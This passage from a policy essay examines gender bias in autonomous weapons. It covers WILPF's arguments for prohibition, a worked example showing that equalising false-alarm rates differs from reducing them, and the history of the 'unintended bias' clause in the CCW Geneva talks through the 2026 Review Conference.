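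The reply refutes the claim that machines could not commit sexual violence, but it does not show that anyone is likely to build one that would. Some soldiers rape without orders, and replacing soldiers with machines could prevent some of those crimes. The benefit would probably be small, because a weapon that strikes from a distance does not replace the soldiers who search houses, run checkpoints and guard prisoners.

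WILPF's other reply is more plausible. War raises the risk of sexual violence during and after the fighting, by displacing people and deepening existing inequalities. If autonomous weapons made governments readier to go to war, sexual violence could increase even if no machine committed it. This argument depends on the earlier claim that such weapons lower the threshold for war. WILPF supports that claim by analogy with drones, and nobody has yet been able to test it.

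### Would more accurate weapons spare civilians?

A more serious objection to prohibition is that a weapon that better distinguishes civilians from combatants could save lives. Acheson (2023) reports in *Affrontare i costruttori di guerra* that the United States and Japan said at the Geneva talks in March 2023 that autonomous weapons would help armed forces comply with humanitarian law. Japan expected faster data processing to make targeting more precise and accurate. Acheson replied that the same speed would let armed forces kill more people sooner.

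Lucy Suchman gives a sharper answer in *Algorithmic Warfare*, arguing that claims about accuracy often confuse whether a weapon hits its designated target with the decision about who is a legitimate target. A missile may land exactly where its operator aimed and still kill the wrong person, because better guidance cannot correct a mistaken belief about who that person is. This does not fully answer the objection, since its supporters also hope that AI will identify people better, but they have to show this separately.

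Provan reports that, for strikes in Gaza, officials set limits in advance on how many civilians could be killed, allowing up to 15 for a low-ranking militant and up to 100 for a senior one. Those limits would have applied even if a system had identified every militant correctly. According to a former Israeli chief of staff, AI also raised the number of targets from at most 50 a year to 100 a day. That increase could mean more civilian deaths even if the error rate per target fell.

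None of this proves that AI must make war worse. Provan cites a proposal by the researcher Brianna Rosen that commanders use the time AI saves to pause, review targets more carefully and consider alternatives. Doing so might well spare civilians. There is no public comparison of the same campaign with and without AI, and the high death toll in Gaza does not by itself show how much the software contributed. Acheson's case that AI is unreliable may also weaken as the technology improves. The 2025 submission still listed speech recognition that performs worse on women's voices, a gap that has since closed or reversed in many models.

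### What correcting bias would achieve

Supporters of testing and supporters of prohibition disagree mainly about whether correcting bias protects people or makes an unacceptable practice work better. In an invented example, an armed force uses software to flag suspected fighters in a town of 5,000 men and 5,000 women. The fighters are 250 of the men and 10 of the women, which leaves 4,750 civilian men and 4,990 civilian women. The false-alarm rate is the share of civilians whom the software wrongly flags.

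| False-alarm rates | Civilian men flagged | Civilian women flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for men, 1% for women | 475 | 50 | 525 |
| 5% for both | 238 | 250 | 487 |
| 1% for both | 48 | 50 | 97 |

(The totals are rounded after adding.)

At the original setting, the software is ten times as likely to flag a civilian man as a civilian woman. Developers could remove this difference by lowering the rate for men and raising the rate for women until both are 5 per cent. The software would then pass an audit that checked only for equal error rates. But the total number of civilians flagged would fall only from 525 to 487, and a civilian woman's risk would be five times what it was. Lowering the men's rate to the women's original 1 per cent would do far more good, because it would spare more than 400 men without adding to the risk for women.

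Making errors equal is therefore a different aim from reducing them. It also matters what the percentage measures. If the software in the first row found all 260 fighters, it would flag 785 people, two-thirds of them civilians, even though its highest false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. The 10 per cent that Abraham reported for Lavender seems to be the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so it is not comparable with the false-alarm rate. A useful gender review would have to report both measures, separately for men and women.

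Even the last row leaves open whether software should select people at all. Human Rights Watch has argued that it should not, in a report that extends the debate to police use in peacetime. As quoted by Common Dreams, Human Rights Watch said that its human dignity objection would remain even if autonomous weapons made no errors, because they cannot be programmed to value human life. Anyone who accepts this argument would still object to a weapon that passed a bias test. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) proposes a narrower prohibition than WILPF's. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people but leave room to regulate, rather than ban, those aimed at objects such as missiles or vehicles.

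Deliberate discrimination also limits what testing can achieve. WILPF warns that a government could program a weapon to attack people because of their gender, race or sexual orientation. A developer may want to repair an accidental fault, but a government's own review is unlikely to correct bias that the government intended. Acheson also doubts that developers will repair accidental faults, citing 2025 instructions from the US standards institute NIST that removed "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partner scientists.

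Bode (2024), who studies autonomous weapons at the University of Southern Denmark, considers more than error rates but does not call for a ban. She first made her argument at a UNIDIR event during that year's Geneva talks. Like Chandler, she finds bias at every stage of a system's life, so rebalancing a data set addresses only part of the problem. Systems that worked acceptably in tests have later proved biased. Bode concludes that technical fixes are not enough and that the professions that build AI must change, including whom they employ and their association of technical skill with masculinity. Her argument is strong against relying on a single test before deployment, but weaker against Chandler's review, which would continue throughout a system's life and include people from outside computer science.

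Bode's argument also complicates WILPF's remedy. Acheson wants human judgement and compassion to restrain violence, but Bode sees AI as bound up with human judgement at every stage, and in Gaza a person reportedly checked targets' sex. Keeping a person in control may preserve the chance of a refusal, which no machine offers, but it does not guarantee a fairer decision. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Women and International Law*, Kanetake (2025) asks which humans "meaningful human control" refers to. She uses liberal, critical race and postmodern feminism to examine who takes part in controlling these weapons and who is absent. The phrase became so prominent without this question being asked, which suggests to her that feminist critiques have yet to reach the negotiations.

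Provan tries to hold both positions. The briefing calls on states to refrain from using AI in the military domain, above all in decisions about force, but it also offers short-term measures because disarmament will take time. They include Chandler's gender-based review, limits on where commanders may use decision-support systems, reviews after each operation and a process for suspending systems that fail. This is a reasonable way to reduce harm from software that armed forces already use, provided that passing a review does not become permission to use it. WILPF has reason to worry about that, since a government could cite a successful bias test to defend the weapon. But if a ban is years away, refusing all correction would leave civilians exposed to fixable errors.

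## What states have accepted about bias and gender in the Geneva talks

States in the Geneva talks have drafted a clause on bias in autonomous weapons, but it does not mention gender. Under the December 2025 version, governments should take measures against "unintended bias". This is closer to Chandler's proposal for testing than to the ban WILPF wants, but much weaker than what Chandler wanted, because the clause is a recommendation in an unfinished draft and does not call for a gender review.

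### How gender fell out of the text

According to UNIDIR (2024), delegations in 2017 and 2018 spoke about including gender perspectives and about the balance of men and women in the room. In 2019 they began to discuss gender and racial bias in data sets and algorithms. An early draft of that year's report included a paragraph on how autonomous weapons might worsen racial and gender discrimination. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta recounted that no state contested the paragraph, yet it was missing from the version delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph was not restored. The chair's report mentioned only "possible bias" in data sets, as a matter that needed clarifying.

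In 2021, ten of the states that wanted a binding rule, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wrote that weapon systems "are not neutral" and that data sets can amplify gender and racial bias. Eight states proposed a draft "Protocol VI" to the CCW, under which each party "shall ensure" that its weapons do not rely on such data sets.

The recordings of 17 May 2023 are the clearest record of what delegations said about gender. They were discussing a draft that mentioned "unintended bias". The Philippines asked for a clearer reference to the risk of racial and gender bias, and Canada wanted the concept to include ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them. Mexico also wanted measures to prevent algorithmic bias, not just mitigate it. The final report included none of these proposals. In it, states agreed on measures to "reduce unintended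 bias" in AI capabilities and to reduce automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily.

An academic analysis of 73 working papers and other submissions from 2017 to 2023, along with recordings of the debates, found that heavily armed states such as the United States, Britain, Russia and Australia had left racial, ethnic and gender bias out of almost all their papers. It concluded that these states had controlled both the discussions and their outcome. The finding about omission is easier to accept than the explanation that these states were in control, because a state can leave gender out of its papers without objecting to it. Attendance may also matter, since fewer than half of African states had joined or signed the treaty, and no Black African state was present at the first meeting of the May 2023 session.

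Some of the same governments address bias in their own policies. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), quotes a US directive of January 2023 promising steps to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". British defence policy warns of discriminatory outcomes from skewed data. The US phrase is very close to the one states adopted in Geneva four months later, though this does not prove that the United States supplied it. In 2022, ten states that wanted a new protocol had written about "unintentional social biases", but they added "including gender and racial bias".

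States have agreed on gender wording more easily outside the CCW. In September 2023, Caribbean states declared that autonomous weapons should not deepen discrimination based on race, gender, age or other status. Only five Caribbean states were parties to the CCW at the time, so most of the region had no vote on the Geneva text.

### The March 2024 working paper

The most direct attempt to bring gender back was *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*, a working paper from March 2024. Its sponsors cited growing documentation of gender and racial bias in AI, argued that systems based on data reproduce existing inequalities, and set out ways to address bias in these weapons. In *Falling under the radar*, Bode (2024) called that week's debate the group's most substantive on bias so far. The debate took place under risk mitigation and confidence building, not in the discussion of what the law should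 prohibit.

Accounts differ on who sponsored the paper. Both Bode and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* name six states: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. The same six hosted a lunchtime event with UNIDIR, according to the institute's *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (2024). Blanchard and Bruun cite a version dated 8 March, the last day of the session, that adds Austria, Belgium and Uruguay. By August, UNIDIR's *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) counted ten sponsors but did not list them. Most likely six states started the paper and others joined later. Luxembourg may be the tenth because it co-hosted the August event, but that does not show it sponsored the paper.

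States disagreed in March about what bias is. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the United States, South Korea and Austria all spoke in a debate over whether bias is wanted or unwanted and intended or unintended. Engineers often use the word neutrally. A self-driving car trained in London will drive better there than elsewhere, and its makers may want that. In the same sense, a weapon designed to find tanks has to be biased towards tanks. Other researchers use "bias" only for unfair treatment of a group of people.

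Blanchard and Bruun think the states that raised the subject mostly share the second concern. They suggest defining bias as skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class. States have not adopted this definition, which would require a government to justify different behaviour towards men and women even if nobody had intended it.

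### How the wording changed

The group has worked since 2024 on the rolling text. The table compares its wording on bias with two earlier texts.

| Text | Wording on bias |
|---|---|
| Draft Protocol VI, from eight states | States "shall ensure" that weapons do not rely on data sets that can amplify social biases, "including gender and racial bias" |
| GGE report, May 2023 | Measures to "reduce unintended bias" in AI capabilities |
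| Rolling text, as of September 2024 | Refers to "unwanted bias" in data sets |
| Rolling text before the December 2025 revision | "Detect, correct or mitigate" bias, with a specific reference to AI models |
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | States "should" take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", including in data sets |

The 2024 wording comes from *The issue of bias*, a paper by Colijn and Podar (2024) for the advocacy group Encode Justice. They objected that unwanted bias in data and unwanted automation bias were only part of the problem, and defined bias as any flaw that makes a system's estimate differ from the true value. Even this definition would miss gender bias in Chandler's sense when a system's estimates are accurate.

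Before the December revision, a government that only mitigated bias might have done enough, since "or" left it a choice. The new wording calls for prevention as well, which is part of what Mexico wanted in 2023. However, the revision dropped "detect", and a government cannot prevent a bias it has not looked for. The chair also removed the reference to AI models. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports the chair's explanation that the aim was to avoid limiting the clause to such models, not to exclude them. That aim is reasonable, but the clause now mentions only data sets as a source of bias, although Bode and Chandler both found that bias also enters through design and use.

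Other parts of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) could still help. Under the text, states should conduct legal reviews, and should test weapons in realistic simulations so that commanders and operators understand their limits. A government could carry out the gender review that Mohan and Cho proposed as part of these steps, but the text would not require it. States should also restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out weapons that target people, and so remove much of the danger of mistaking a civilian man for a fighter. Some participants in the January 2026 consultation thought this wording was not clear enough and asked for an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

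### What the clause leaves open

The bias clause is in the fourth of the text's five parts, or "boxes", which lists what states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Elsewhere the draft is firmer. Using a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is "prohibited", and states "must" ensure that individuals are accountable. Even if the rest of the text became a treaty, a government that ignored the bias clause would not break a rule unless the biased weapon also violated a separate rule.

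This is why some observers at the January consultation wanted a stronger link between bias and humanitarian law, especially the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. A few also said that legal reviews, testing and training should be obligations. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) tie bias to the same rules as the DCAF roundtable did, but put most weight on the duty to take precautions. If the text made this link, a government could not treat addressing a known bias as merely good practice. The link could protect civilian men whom a system wrongly treats as fighters even if it did not mention gender.

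The word "unintended" creates a different gap. If a commander deliberately sets a weapon to treat men of military age as targets, the clause does not apply because the bias is intended. The draft separately prohibits attacks on civilians, but the commander may claim to believe that the men are fighters. The word could also make accidental bias seem less serious. In 2017 the United States argued that prohibitions should concern intentional wrongdoing, and that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war. If states treated unintended bias as a malfunction, they could accept the clause and still deny responsibility for deaths caused by the bias. But if a weapon repeatedly makes the same error about the same group, the error is hard to describe as an accident once the weapon's users know about it.

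"As much as possible" sets no limit on how much bias may remain. The phrase has a practical justification, because a duty to remove all bias would be impossible to meet. Stop Killer Robots accepts that developers can mitigate bias but not eliminate it. Taken strictly, the draft Protocol VI might have ruled out most weapons that rely on machine learning. Supporters of a ban may welcome that, but states that want to keep such weapons would not agree to it. A middle course would be to require states to measure errors by gender, age and race and to stop using a weapon whose errors prevent lawful targeting, but the December text includes neither requirement.

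### Treaty supporters and defenders of existing law

Many states want a binding treaty. In a *Working paper* on behalf of 44 parties, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) backed the rolling text as a basis for fulfilling the group's mandate. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that more than 70 states supported negotiations based on the text by the end of the March 2026 session. Varella coordinates Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a treaty but also publishes some of the most detailed public accounts of the talks.

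The states that want a treaty differ slightly from those that want stronger language on bias. Eight of the nine known sponsors of the 2024 bias paper are among the 44 parties. Canada, the exception, has asked for gender wording since at least 2023 but prefers to build on existing law. In 2024 it joined the United States, Britain, Japan and six others in proposing draft articles with prohibitions "on the basis of" humanitarian law. The group submitted draft articles again in 2025, with Czechia as an additional sponsor, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

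The United States and Russia have resisted going much beyond existing law. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, reports that both, along with India, Israel and a few others, wanted to keep to language that states had already agreed on. Russia called it premature to frame the text around prohibitions and regulations, and the United States did not want to reopen debates that had taken a long time to settle. A serious argument for this position is that humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and the use of indiscriminate weapons, so a weapon too biased to tell civilians from fighters would be unlawful even without a new rule.

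Pakistan replied that states would not have needed three years if they only meant to readopt earlier conclusions. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a related point in March 2026, saying the text should clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures. This argument is persuasive on bias, because a general duty to distinguish civilians does not specify which errors a developer should measure or when a commander should stop using a system.

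The bias wording that states accepted in 2023 did not mention gender. Keeping to agreed language therefore leaves gender out unless a delegation asks for new wording. But the American and Russian objections that Varella describes were about legal concepts and human control, so they do not show what either government thinks about a gender reference.

One of those objections still matters for bias. In August 2024 both countries opposed a paragraph requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The United States said that existing law does not require this. In January 2026 some participants complained that the new draft had no language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Without it, investigators may be unable to find out whether a system attacked someone for carrying a weapon, for their clothing or for their sex, and the bias clause would be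 much harder to apply. The 2024 text also left out human rights law, which removed an obvious legal basis for a rule against discrimination. Austria, Brazil, Switzerland and a group of 16 mostly Latin American states objected to this omission.

### The 2026 sessions and the Review Conference

During the March 2026 session, the chair revised the first three boxes of the draft but not the fourth, which contains the bias clause. The main dispute was over human control, a term the United States proposed replacing with "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations rejected this as too weak. The group's final session, scheduled for 31 August to 4 September, was to settle what it would send to the CCW's Review Conference in November.

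Most states went into that conference favouring a binding agreement, while countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference closed on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports a target date of 2028. The previous mandate, quoted in Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025), covered only "a set of elements of an instrument". States have thus moved from collecting possible contents to writing the instrument itself, but have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

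Supporters of a treaty got less than they wanted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and the conference ended without a treaty mandate. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said military powers had imposed many obstacles.

The new instrument may not include the bias clause. All wording in the December draft was provisional, on the principle that no part had consensus until the whole text did. The new work also requires consensus, so any state can still object to the clause, or to a reference to gender in it, before the talks end in 2028.
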